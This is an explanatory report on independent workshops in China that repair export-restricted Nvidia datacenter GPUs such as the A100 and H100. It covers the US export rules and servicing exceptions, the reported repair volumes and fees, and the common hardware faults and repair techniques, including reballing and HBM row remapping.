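# The repair and refurbishment of restricted Nvidia datacenter GPUs in China

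## Why do restricted Nvidia GPUs in China need independent repairers?

A small trade of independent workshops in China repairs restricted Nvidia GPUs without the manufacturer's help. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Much of the world trains and runs AI models on datacenter GPUs designed by Nvidia, a US company, and since 2022 the United States has barred the sale of the most powerful ones to China. Chinese operators have these chips despite the ban, and by July 2025 around a dozen small firms offered to repair them when they broke. Two of those firms, both in Shenzhen, worked mostly on the H100, which the United States banned from China before it launched.

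Independent firms repair restricted Nvidia GPUs in China because US export rules have not kept the GPUs out of the country but do keep out most of Nvidia's servicing. Reuters described the trade as a business that "in theory, shouldn't exist". Most public knowledge of it still comes from that July 2025 Reuters story, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, whose sources in the trade were anonymous.

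In this report, a restricted GPU is one that US rules bar from export to China without a license, regardless of how or when it got there. A smuggled GPU is a restricted GPU that reached China in breach of those rules. Large-scale smuggling is well documented. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity smuggled through 2025 equaled that of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Chinese companies also bought many restricted GPUs legally before the rules covered them, and those GPUs break as well.

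### The processors and their servers

The A100 dates from 2020 and its successor, the H100, from 2022. Each comes as either a plug-in card or a server module. The card fits into a PCIe slot, the kind that holds the graphics card in a desktop PC. The module, which Nvidia calls SXM, bolts flat onto a large board inside the server, and the usual machine for training AI models has eight modules on one board. The A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, also comes in both forms. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* lists PCIe cards with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and an SXM module with 80.

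That memory is called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. It consists of stacked memory chips sealed into the same package as the processor, a few millimeters away. An AI model is a very large set of numbers that the processor has to fetch from memory over and over, so the speed of the memory often limits the speed of the whole GPU. HBM is fast because it is so close to the processor and has so many parallel connections to it. But because the stacks are sealed into the package, nobody can pull out a bad one and push in a new one, as they could with the memory in an ordinary computer.

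NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. Large models do not fit on a single GPU, so operators spread them over several GPUs, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. On the A100, NVLink moves 600 gigabytes a second, roughly nine times what the PCIe slot can carry. Eight GPUs linked this way behave almost like one large processor, and a job spread across all eight can stall when one of them fails.

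### What the United States has barred, and since when

The restrictions began with a letter from the US government to Nvidia. Nvidia disclosed the letter in a securities filing on August 31, 2022, though news reports usually date the ban to September. In the filing, Nvidia named the A100 and the forthcoming H100 and reported that up to $400 million of sales were at risk (Fortune, 2022). As quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. In October 2022, the Commerce Department issued rules for advanced chips from any company.

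A chip that fell below the limit on either of the two measures stayed legal, so Nvidia made the A800, an A100 with its NVLink slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second (CRN, *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version Of Banned-In-China A800*). Link speed was the only difference between the two chips, according to Lenovo Press's product guide. Nvidia also made the H800, an H100 with slower links. The loophole lasted about a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, rewrote the thresholds in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) so that slower links no longer exempted a powerful chip. Lenovo marked its A800 products as withdrawn on October 26.

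Nvidia then designed a much weaker processor for China, the H20. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that the H20 also needed an export license, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The US government reversed its decision in July 2025, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, according to Epoch AI.

The H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, has had a similar history. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The performance score is essentially trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a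 second, so it scores about 15,800. The B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion and scores about 36,000, so it remains under the presumption of denial, although the rule does not mention Blackwell by name.

Few licensed chips reached mainland China. The first H200s shipped in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reports that they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's datacenter revenue that quarter. Sales of licensed chips from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100, H200 and H20) reached $2.4 billion in the following quarter. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters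 report of her statement, adds that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

So an owner whose H100 fails cannot count on buying a lawful substitute. Replacements are also expensive. In mid-2025 a server with eight H20s was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan (about $139,400), according to industry sources in the BNN Bloomberg story, and the H20 is better suited to running trained models than to training new ones. A smuggled server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan.

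### How owners elsewhere get a failed GPU replaced

In most countries, an operator with a dead H100 has little reason to look for a repair shop. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the warranty normally lasts three years and that Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that proves defective within that time. The three-year figure is plausible, but Nvidia's public warranty page, *Product Warranties*, doesn't confirm it. The page lists gaming cards, workstation cards and developer kits but not the A100 or H100, and says only that the warranty period varies by product and region.

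Nvidia also asks customers to go to their distributor or reseller first. Most datacenter GPUs are sold inside complete servers from companies such as Dell or Supermicro, so customers often contact the server maker first. The customer exchanges the failed GPU for a working one and doesn't have to find out which component failed.

Owners of smuggled GPUs cannot turn to Nvidia for a replacement, because a replacement is itself an export. Nvidia would need a license to exchange a dead H100 in Beijing for a working one, just as it would to sell one there. US rules contain an exception for servicing, known as RPL. However, eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* requires anyone who sends replacements on from a third country to make sure that the original equipment reached its present location in accordance with US law, which a smuggled GPU did not. Sending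 the chip abroad for repair would not help either, because returning it to China would be a new violation.

Warranty claims on smuggled servers are probably also impractical. In the largest smuggling case that Epoch AI describes, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of moving $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a front company that sent the servers on to China. Any warranty on such a server would belong to the front company. A claim would mean giving the manufacturer a serial number and answering questions about the server's location, which smugglers and their customers would want to avoid.

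An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that only the company and its authorized partners can provide the support that customers need, and called the use of restricted products without it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an interest in that view, since it sells the authorized support and is under political pressure over smuggling. Some owners pay for independent repairs, which suggests that they consider the GPUs worth using without Nvidia's support. Reuters reported that buying, selling and repairing the GPUs is not illegal in China.

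### GPUs that Chinese companies bought legally

The case is less clear for A100s bought before the August 2022 letter and for A800s and H800s bought before October 2023. Their owners broke no rule, but the hardware is now restricted, and a new unit of the same model needs a license. The table shows which models could have come to China lawfully.

| GPU | Lawful sales to China | What a unit found there probably is |
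|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to August 2022 | A lawful purchase or a smuggled GPU |
| H100 | None known | Smuggled |
| A800, H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | A lawful purchase |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025; US permission again from July 2025 | A lawful purchase |
| H200 | Licensed shipments in 2026 | Smuggled, if it arrived before the licensed shipments |
| B200 | None known | Smuggled |

The regulations look somewhat more permissive than Reuters suggested when it wrote, without qualification, that Nvidia cannot legally provide repairs or replacements for restricted products in China. In December 2025 the general conditions on license exceptions, BIS's *Part 740*, still included RPL, which covers servicing and replacement parts, among the few exceptions available for advanced chips bound for China. BIS (2026) referred exporters to the same list in guidance of May 31, 2026. A rule that took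 effect on November 19, 2026 mainly concerns remote access to chips, but it also removes several license exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the removed exceptions as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. RPL is much older, so it has probably survived.

RPL offers two narrow routes. Under the first, an exporter may send a one-for-one replacement for a failed part if the equipment around it was lawfully exported. Parts include circuit boards with components mounted on them, which seems to cover a GPU card or module inside a server. The exporter must be the original one or confirm that the original sale was properly authorized. The old part must be destroyed or sent back, and nobody may hold spares in China for later use.

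The other route, replacing a whole defective product, has stricter requirements. The earlier export must have taken place under a license or authorization from BIS, a condition that is hard to meet for an A100 sold in 2021, when no such license applied. The replacement must be free of charge apart from transport and labor. The eCFR text also rules out replacing equipment "worn out from normal use", which fairly describes a GPU that has run day and night for five years.

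It is unclear whether Nvidia has ever used RPL for a Chinese owner of these chips. The 2022 letter required a license even for exports of technology to support the covered products, and Nvidia warned investors that it might be unable to support existing A100 customers, as finanzen.at reported. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reports that a day after that warning, the government allowed exports in support of A100 customers until March 1, 2023, but only for customers in the United States.

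The question matters less each year because the warranties have been running out. If three years is the normal term, cover on the last lawfully sold A100s ended around August 2025, and cover on the last A800s and H800s ended around October 2026. A company that bought longer cover might still have a claim. Nvidia has no reason to give other owners a free replacement, even if RPL is read generously, so owners of legal A100s use the same workshops as owners of smuggled H100s.

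The mix of legal and smuggled GPUs limits what can be inferred from the number of repairs. Reuters treated the rapid growth of the repair business as evidence of significant smuggling. That inference is sound for H100s, since no lawful channel is known to have brought them to China. But an A100 may have been there legally since 2020, and because A100s are older, they probably make up a larger share of repairs than of the GPUs in use. The two Shenzhen firms said they fix mainly H100s, along with A100s and a range of other chips, but the BNN Bloomberg story gives no breakdown by model. Their monthly totals are therefore an upper limit on the number of smuggled GPUs they repair, and the true number could be much lower.

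## Who repairs these GPUs, how many, and for how much?

The two Shenzhen workshops in the July 2025 Reuters story said they could together repair up to 700 Nvidia AI chips a month. One charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, and the other charged about a tenth of the GPU's original price. The workshops also gave the count of around a dozen firms in the trade.

### The two Shenzhen workshops

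The larger business had repaired Nvidia's gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. Its owners then set up a separate company for the AI chips, and by July 2025 that company was repairing up to 500 a month. A co-owner described "really significant repair demand" to Reuters. Reuters gave no staff numbers, but 500 a month is about 23 per working day, which implies a sizable team of technicians unless most of the jobs are simple.

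The company's social media advertising shows a room with space for 256 servers, where it tests repaired GPUs under conditions like those in a customer's data center. Such tests are useful because a damaged GPU can start up normally and then fail after hours of heavy work. But the room seems very large for this purpose, since 256 servers with eight GPUs each would hold 2,048 GPUs, or about four months of the company's maximum output. An eight-H100 server can draw around 10 kilowatts, so a full room would need roughly 2.5 megawatts. The company probably fills only part of the room at a time, or also uses it for other business.

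The smaller firm rented out GPUs until 2025, when it switched to repairing them. It said it could handle up to 200 Nvidia AI chips a month. Reuters did not explain the switch, but a rental business has to keep its own GPUs running and knows other companies that own them, so repair would have been a natural next step.

According to BNN Bloomberg, repairers generally offer these services:

- software testing
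- fan repair
- diagnosis and repair of faults in the printed circuit board
- diagnosis and repair of faults in the GPU's memory
- replacement of broken parts

These jobs vary widely in difficulty, so the monthly totals may include many quick ones. A software test may involve no soldering, while a memory fault in an A100 or H100 usually lies in the sealed HBM. Fan repair is an odd item, because the standard A100 and H100 cards and modules have no fans and rely on those in the server. The workshops presumably also service whole servers or other kinds of card. Reuters published no breakdown by type of fault and no success rate, so it is unclear how many of the 700 GPUs a month would go back into service.

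### What a repair costs

The gaming-card firm charges by the complexity of the problem, while the former rental firm charges by the value of the GPU. Taken literally, the rental firm's policy would make an easy repair on an H100 cost more than a difficult one on an A100. The two firms' fees fall in the same range for GPUs that originally sold for 100,000 to 200,000 yuan ($14,000 to $28,000). An H100 cost roughly $30,000 new outside China, and a tenth of that, about $3,000, is slightly more than the gaming-card firm's top fee.

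It is unclear whether "original selling price" means Nvidia's price or the price the Chinese owner paid. Thubron's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives black-market prices of $45,000 to $53,000 for an H100 and $20,000 to $30,000 for an A100. A tenth of those prices would be $4,500 to $5,300 for an H100 and $2,000 to $3,000 for an A100. But Reuters did not connect the fee to black-market prices, and a fee based on Nvidia's lower price fits better with what the competing firm charges.

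At full capacity, the gaming-card firm would take in 5 to 10 million yuan a month ($0.7 million to $1.4 million). Thubron's subtitle describes companies in the trade as "making a fortune", but Reuters reported nothing about their costs or profits. A workshop has to pay for parts, skilled labor and electricity for testing, and perhaps for GPUs it damages.

These fees date from mid-2025, and hardware prices have since risen sharply. James reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price by June 2026, to as much as $82,000. If such a server holds eight GPUs, that is about $10,000 per GPU, up from around $3,400. At the earlier price, a 20,000-yuan repair would have cost most of an A100's value. Repairers could now charge more, but no report shows whether they do.

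### How reliable are the figures?

Outsiders cannot check the two anonymous firms' figures. Reuters described the test room from the company's advertising and did not mention a visit. Both firms had a commercial reason to exaggerate, since a busy workshop looks competent. But the sources also did not want to attract attention from US or Chinese authorities, which gave them a reason to understate the size of the business.

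Both monthly figures are also maximums. A workshop that can repair 500 GPUs in a good month may average far fewer over a year.

The count of a dozen firms is weaker still, because it is two companies' estimate of their own competition. They probably know their main rivals, at least in their own city, but are less likely to know about repair teams inside large data centers or general electronics workshops that occasionally take in an A100, so the count may be too low. It could also be too high if it includes firms that advertise AI chip repair but rarely do any. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent shops in China that sometimes work on restricted GPUs, which is evidence that the trade exists but doesn't support any particular estimate of its size.

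Many articles about the trade are rewrites of the Reuters story rather than separate evidence, and several of them changed its facts. Reuters placed only the two firms it interviewed in Shenzhen and gave no location for the others. The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100* placed all of them there and changed "around a dozen" to "at least a dozen". It also said the test room contained 256 servers, while Reuters had reported only that the room could accommodate that many. Notebookcheck also placed roughly a dozen workshops in Shenzhen.

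The repair totals also changed. Benzinga's *Chinese Repair Shops Quietly Keep Smuggled Nvidia AI Chips Alive* attributed the 500 repairs a month to both firms, and its headline described them all as H100 repairs. Wccftech's *Booming China NVIDIA AI GPU Repair Shops Charge As Much As $2,400* said "some" shops had a capacity of 500, although Reuters reported that figure for only one. Wccftech also gave the top fee as $2,400 instead of $2,800. Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China* described repairs "on a large scale", a judgment that depends on how many restricted GPUs are in use.

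The most consequential change came in TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips*, which multiplied the 500 repairs a month by "roughly 12 similar firms" to suggest tens of thousands of chips a year. Twelve firms at that rate would repair 72,000 a year. This assumes that every firm is as large as the larger of the two Reuters interviewed, but the other reported less than half that capacity.

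### How many GPUs could the whole trade repair?

The two firms could together repair up to 700 GPUs a month, which is the only figure the evidence directly supports. Any estimate for the whole trade is an extrapolation. If there are twelve firms and each can handle 200 to 500 GPUs a month, their combined capacity is 2,400 to 6,000 a month.

| Assumption | GPUs a month | GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|
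| The two interviewed firms at their stated maximums | 700 | 8,400 |
| Extrapolation: twelve firms at 200 a month each | 2,400 | 28,800 |
| Extrapolation: twelve firms at 500 a month each | 6,000 | 72,000 |

Using the two known firms' own figures and varying only the other ten would narrow the monthly range to 2,700–5,700, but the inputs are too rough for the narrower range to mean much.

The true total could easily be below the extrapolated range, because reporters covering a new trade tend to find the firms that advertise, which are often the larger ones. If the other ten firms averaged only 50 repairs a month, the whole trade would repair 1,200 GPUs a month. A total above 6,000 would require many more firms than the two workshops knew of, or several larger than the gaming-card firm. That is possible, particularly since the trade was growing fast in 2025, but there is no published evidence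 for it.

All these figures measure repair capacity, not the number of smuggled GPUs that return to service. Some GPUs are beyond repair, others come back to the workshop more than once, and the totals include legally bought GPUs.

### Why Shenzhen?

A repair workshop needs a quick supply of components and people who can solder them, and Shenzhen has long had both. In November 2026 the Washington Post found sellers in Huaqiangbei, the city's huge electronics market district, offering restricted Nvidia chips alongside motherboards and consumer drones, according to Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026). A repairer can therefore buy both ordinary board components and restricted GPUs there.

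As the gaming-card firm shows, some of the skills come from repairing gaming cards. Gaming cards and datacenter GPUs both have a large processor soldered to a circuit board, surrounded by components that regulate its power supply. A technician who has spent years finding short circuits on gaming cards can apply the same methods to an A100 card. The main exception is memory, which on a gaming card consists of separate chips that a technician can remove one at a time.

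Some Shenzhen companies do this sort of soldering on an industrial scale. 3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a firm, CT, that buys RTX 5090s, high-end gaming cards, and tests each card's processor and memory. CT then moves the working chips to new boards with coolers better suited to servers. It has enough cards to supply entire assembly lines. Repairers can also move a GPU's processor to a new board when the original is beyond repair, so workers from such a line would have useful experience for a repair workshop.

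Other repairers may have trained in cryptocurrency mining, though Reuters did not mention mining and no known source traces an AI chip repairer back to it. The explanation is plausible because miners ran gaming cards around the clock for years, and the technicians who kept those cards running would have needed other work after Ethereum, the main currency mined on them, abandoned mining in September 2022. *倒卖B300*, an October 2026 investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing into the resale of servers with Nvidia's B300 (a more powerful successor to the B200), lists bitcoin miners among the newcomers to the trade, but as brokers, along with restaurant owners and gold dealers.

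Shenzhen also borders Hong Kong, a major transit point for restricted servers. Caijing reports that some people in the trade believe nearly all such servers enter the mainland through Shenzhen before going on to data centers elsewhere. In September 2026, a broker whom the magazine calls Zhang Yilin visited three Hong Kong warehouses with a Shenzhen client and counted at least four B300, eight H100 and more than ten H200 servers. A server damaged on the way can therefore reach a repairer soon after it crosses the border. Owners in other provinces can send a failed GPU to Shenzhen by courier, since a GPU is small relative to its value.

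### Who are the customers?

Reuters did not name any customers or describe them by type, but its industry sources said that some of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years. This suggests that the customers include data centers, as does the gaming-card firm's decision to imitate a data center for its tests.

The Chinese government and military are possible customers, but there is no direct evidence that they use these workshops. Reuters cited public tenders as proof that both had bought banned Nvidia chips, but did not link either to a repairer. Pakistan Today reprinted the story as *China’s underground Nvidia chip repair industry booms amid US export bans*, with a new subheading that attributed the surge in demand partly to "military-linked buyers", a claim the text of the story does not support.

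Many repair customers are probably companies that own GPUs and rent them to others. Large Chinese technology companies often avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their books because they fear US sanctions, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. They can instead rent computing capacity from a less visible owner, who must then handle breakdowns or pass on that responsibility under the contract.

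One such owner is a former investment bank partner, whom Caijing calls Lin Qian, who built a data center in Guizhou province with friends in 2025. It has about 512 H200s, 128 H100s and 64 B300s, and the Chinese counting word suggests that these are whole servers. If so, at eight GPUs per server, the site has around 5,600 GPUs. The partners lease all of it to a large internet company, and it runs at full capacity. Nobody has reported whether the site uses an independent repairer. But its owners would have trouble getting support from Nvidia, since the H100s and probably most of the H200s must have been smuggled, and they risk losing rental income whenever a server is idle.

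### Do Chinese workshops repair newer chips?

There is no public documentation of whether any Chinese workshop repairs H200s or Blackwell GPUs. Web searches in Chinese and English in late 2026 found no later report on the size of the trade, no Chinese repairer's price list and no Chinese advertisement for work on these models. The searches did not cover Chinese-language news databases, and the gaming-card firm advertised on social media, where outsiders can easily miss such offers, so the lack of results is weak evidence that the service doesn't exist. The "range of other chips" that the two Shenzhen firms mentioned in 2025 could already have included H200s.

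At least one independent workshop outside China advertises H200 repair. In an undated advertisement, *Datacenter GPU Repair*, Ekoi, based in Japan, offers to repair H100s and H200s and to replace individual stacks of HBM. It refuses A100s and older models, boards with severe physical damage, and the B100 and B200, which it says are still under Nvidia's warranty.

The warranty argument does not apply to smuggled Blackwell GPUs in China. In April 2026, when B300 servers were approaching $1 million there, Nvidia warned that diverted systems would receive no service or support, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. Caijing reports that by October 10 the price in Shenzhen had passed 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million), compared with a factory price of about $550,000.

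If the former rental firm applied its usual rate to that factory price, counting an eighth of the server's price for each GPU, repairing one B300 would cost roughly $6,900. At the October price, the owner would have paid around $300,000 per GPU. Chinese workshops therefore have a strong incentive to learn Blackwell repair before workshops in countries where Nvidia still replaces failed GPUs under warranty.

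## What fails in a datacenter GPU, and what can a workshop fix?

A workshop can repair many faults on a datacenter GPU's circuit board, such as bad connectors, dead power components and cracked solder joints. It can do much less about faults inside the sealed package that holds the processor and the HBM. The GPU can replace a limited number of bad memory rows with spares, but when those run out the owner usually needs a new package or a new GPU.

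Chinese workshops have not published repair records, so the best evidence on specific faults comes from Nvidia's manuals, packaging research, a study of a US supercomputer and an advertisement from a repairer in Japan.

### How do operators find out what is wrong?

The first sign of trouble is often a stopped job and a numbered message in the server's log. These messages, which Nvidia calls XID errors, come from its driver, the software that connects the GPU to the operating system. The table lists some common XID errors and the first responses that Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage* recommends.

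| XID | What happened | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | A memory error was too large to correct | Reset the GPU if XID 63 or 64 follows; otherwise run Nvidia's diagnostics |
| 63 | The GPU marked a bad memory row for replacement | Reset the GPU when convenient |
| 64 | The row replacement failed | Reboot the server immediately |
| 74 | An NVLink connection had an error | Check the connections, then run diagnostics |
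| 79 | The driver lost contact with the GPU | Take the server out of use and contact the vendor |
| 94 | A memory error affected one program | Restart that program |
| 95 | A memory error may have spread further | Reboot the server |

An XID describes a symptom, and very different faults can produce the same symptom. Nvidia's *XID Errors* gives the example of a message that seems to indicate a bug in the user's program when the cause could be corrupted memory. Engineers therefore look at which codes appear together. Nvidia's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* includes ranked rules for interpreting these combinations.

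Misreading an error code can send a healthy GPU to a repairer. Huawei Cloud's *What Can I Do If an Xid Error Is Displayed* treats XID 74 and XID 79 as signs of faulty hardware that must go offline for repair. But Dell's *PowerEdge:XE9680* describes GPUs disappearing from an eight-GPU server with the same two codes, and attributes the problem to retimers, chips that clean up the signals passing between a GPU and the rest of the server. The lost GPU might return after a power cycle, and a GPU in another slot might disappear next. Dell's remedy was new firmware for H100 and H200 servers. In May 2026 the page still listed the versions for the H800 and H20 as "TBD".

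Replacing parts does not always clear an error either. Dell's *PowerEdge* support notes describe two H100 NVL cards, a version that works in linked pairs, which failed a diagnostic test because some of their NVLinks were inactive. The warning remained after someone replaced both cards, the bridges between them and the risers that held them. Nothing was broken, because the card has 18 links and normally uses only 12.

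### Cooling, connectors and links to other GPUs

Cooling faults are the easiest to fix, and many are outside the GPU. In its H100 product brief, Nvidia (2023) calls for enough server airflow to keep the 350-watt card within its temperature limits.

A GPU with poor cooling runs hot, slows down and may fail under load. An engineer who blogs as vineethac logged temperatures of 88°C on H100s and found that they all passed a long diagnostic test once the server fans ran at maximum speed. Overheating can also occur when the thermal paste, which carries heat from the package to the heat sink, dries out. Shilov's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* lists dried-out paste among the effects of continuous heavy use. A workshop can replace the paste.

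Connectors wear out through repeated insertion and as parts expand with heat, according to Ensei, a Japan-based repairer whose web address uses the name Ekoi. Ensei advertises repairs to bent pins, cracked housings and lifted solder pads. A poor contact can cause XID 79, and removing and reseating the module may fix it. If the connector is damaged, a technician has to straighten its pins or solder on a new connector.

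Faults in the links between GPUs are harder to locate. In an eight-GPU server, NVLink signals leave the module through its connectors, cross the server board and pass through switch chips, so the NVLink error code, XID 74, does not show which of these parts is faulty. A technician can move the suspect module to another slot, and if the fault moves with it, the module is probably faulty. A workshop that receives only the module cannot run this test, so it may return a working GPU to a faulty server.

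*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzed error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 448 A100s and 608 H100s, and found that many NVLink errors do little harm. On the A100s, an NVLink error had a 54% chance of ending the job running at the time, and 42% of the errors affected more than one GPU. The H100s had no NVLink errors, but this may not apply to ordinary eight-H100 servers because Delta's H100s are part of the GH200, a combined processor that links them closely to an Nvidia CPU.

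### Power circuitry and board traces

The processor runs on roughly one volt but can draw hundreds of watts, so it needs a very large current. Voltage regulators around the package step down the server's higher-voltage supply. Their power transistors switch on and off at high speed, and heat or a voltage spike can destroy them. Ensei lists the usual symptoms as intermittent crashes and a board that will not start.

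A repairer can often find a burned-out transistor with a meter or a thermal camera and solder in a new one. But if a failed regulator has passed too much voltage to the processor, new power components will not revive the GPU.

Traces, the thin copper tracks in the board, can corrode, or crack when the board bends. Some are hidden in the board's inner layers. The repairer can bridge a break with a fine wire, but this works best for power and simple on-off signals, because the wire distorts the fast data signals that travel between a GPU and the rest of the server.

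### Solder joints and reballing

The package sits on a grid of solder balls that connect it to the board. The silicon, the package's base and the board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so each cycle of heating and cooling strains the balls, and eventually some crack. A cracked ball may still make contact at some temperatures, so the GPU can work when cold and fail when hot, or the reverse.

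Reflow is the quicker remedy. The technician heats the package until the solder melts and the cracks close. Reballing is more thorough. The technician removes the package, cleans off the old solder, places new balls with a stencil and solders the package back on. Ensei takes X-ray images to find the broken joints, then uses either method.

Reballing can also cause new faults, as a repair in Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* shows. The fans and lights on the cracked card came on, but it produced no picture. A memory test pointed to one chip, and the card started after the technician reballed it. Then the fans jumped to full speed and the computer could no longer detect the card, so he reballed the processor as well. That left a short circuit at the memory chip he had repaired, and he had to replace the chip. The heating had probably also widened the original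 crack. The card passed its stress tests after he ran three wires across the broken connections.

An H100 is riskier to repair because its memory is in the same package as its processor, so a mistake with the heat can ruin both. Packages of this kind are also large, many of them more than 60 millimeters on a side, according to *Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* (Hunt, Bader and colleagues, 2021). A large package tends to warp as it heats up, which makes it harder to get every solder ball to join.

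Reballing also doesn't renew the joints inside the package. According to Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, the processor and HBM stacks in an H100 sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The interposer sits on a substrate, effectively a small circuit board, and the balls that reballing replaces are under the substrate. *PlaceIT* (2025) describes the same arrangement for this type of package, and *HexaMesh* (2022) gives typical distances between neighboring joints.

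| Joint | What it connects | Typical spacing | Does reballing renew it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder balls | Substrate to circuit board | 0.5–1 mm | Yes |
| C4 bumps | Interposer to substrate | 0.15–0.2 mm | No |
| Microbumps | Processor and HBM to interposer | 0.03–0.06 mm | No |

The heat of a reflow can also soften some of the solder inside the package, so a bad joint there may start working again by accident. This could explain some apparent memory repairs. No published evidence shows how long such a recovery lasts.

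### How the GPU handles bad memory

HBM can tolerate some faults. The GPU stores extra bits, called an error-correcting code, alongside the data. If one bit in a group flips, the GPU can identify and correct it. If two flip, the GPU can detect the error but not correct it, so it logs XID 48 and the program using that memory usually fails.

Each bank of GPU memory has rows of cells, including a few spares. After an uncorrectable error, or repeated single-bit errors in the same place, the GPU marks the bad row and sends all later requests to a spare, leaving no gap in the memory that programs use. This is called row remapping. Nvidia's *Row Remapping* explains that the change takes effect after a reset and lasts for the life of the GPU.

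Cui and colleagues traced one such case on Delta. On November 6, 2024, an H100 logged a double-bit error, and the job running on it failed 11 seconds later. Nothing needed repair, but the server had to finish its other work and reset the GPU before it could accept new jobs, which took about 19 hours.

The GPU has a limited number of spare memory rows. According to Nvidia's *RMA Policy* (RMA is return merchandise authorization, the process for returning a defective product), the GPU sets a failure flag if it has already replaced eight rows in the same bank, if a row it has already replaced fails again, or if it has made 512 replacements in total. In most countries, an owner whose GPU is under warranty can then get a new one once Nvidia's Field Diagnostic tool has confirmed the flag.

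Delta's A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors in about two and a half years and remapped a row every time. Its H100s had 24 in less than five months, and eight of the remappings failed. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to GPUs running out of spare rows, and note that the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory as the A100 but the same limit of 512 spares. But with so few errors across 608 H100s, any single GPU is unlikely to have used all 512. A concentration of faults in one bank, or a second failure of the same row, seems a better explanation.

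When a remapping fails, the GPU can sometimes keep working by shutting down only the affected program and no longer using that part of the memory. Including successful remappings, Delta's H100s limited the damage in 92% of cases. An owner who cannot get a replacement may therefore tolerate occasional crashes, though a bad GPU can become a serious nuisance. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the Delta study, describes a memory error that continued for 17 days because nobody reset the GPU, filling the logs with more than a million duplicate messages.

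The earlier version also found memory to be over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU, but that comparison covered only A100s and A40s, and the A40 has no HBM. The later version identifies memory as the H100's weak point. If Chinese H100s follow the same pattern, the GPUs that the Shenzhen firms say they mainly repair are also the most likely to have faults the firms cannot fix.

According to an Nvidia memory advisory, the company's diagnostics can also repair some H100-generation GPUs by blowing tiny fuses in the chip to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, one of the separate paths to an HBM stack. The GPU then continues to work normally and does not have to be returned. The tool is presumably the Field Diagnostic, which customers have to ask their server vendor about. A Chinese workshop with an unofficial copy might be able to do the same repair, but no report mentions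 a workshop that has one.

Some Blackwell GPUs can do this without a separate tool. According to Nvidia's *RAS Repair*, after two remappings in the same bank, the next uncorrectable error there makes the GPU try to swap in a spare channel. The owner only has to reboot. Smuggled B200s may therefore need a workshop for memory faults less often than H100s do, at least until the spare channels run out.

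### Can a workshop replace a single HBM stack?

Ensei advertises that it can replace individual HBM stacks. Notebookcheck listed "HBM replacement" among the jobs Chinese workshops do, but Reuters had reported only that they diagnose and repair memory faults. There is no direct evidence that any workshop in China replaces individual stacks.

Ensei's claim is doubtful because of how these packages are built. A technician would have to free one stack from the interposer without disturbing the processor next to it. Hardened resin, called underfill, surrounds the microbumps and holds the parts together, and it does not melt when the solder does. The technician would then have to clean the exposed contacts, align a new stack and join all of its microbumps, which carry 1,024 data connections as well as those for power and control.

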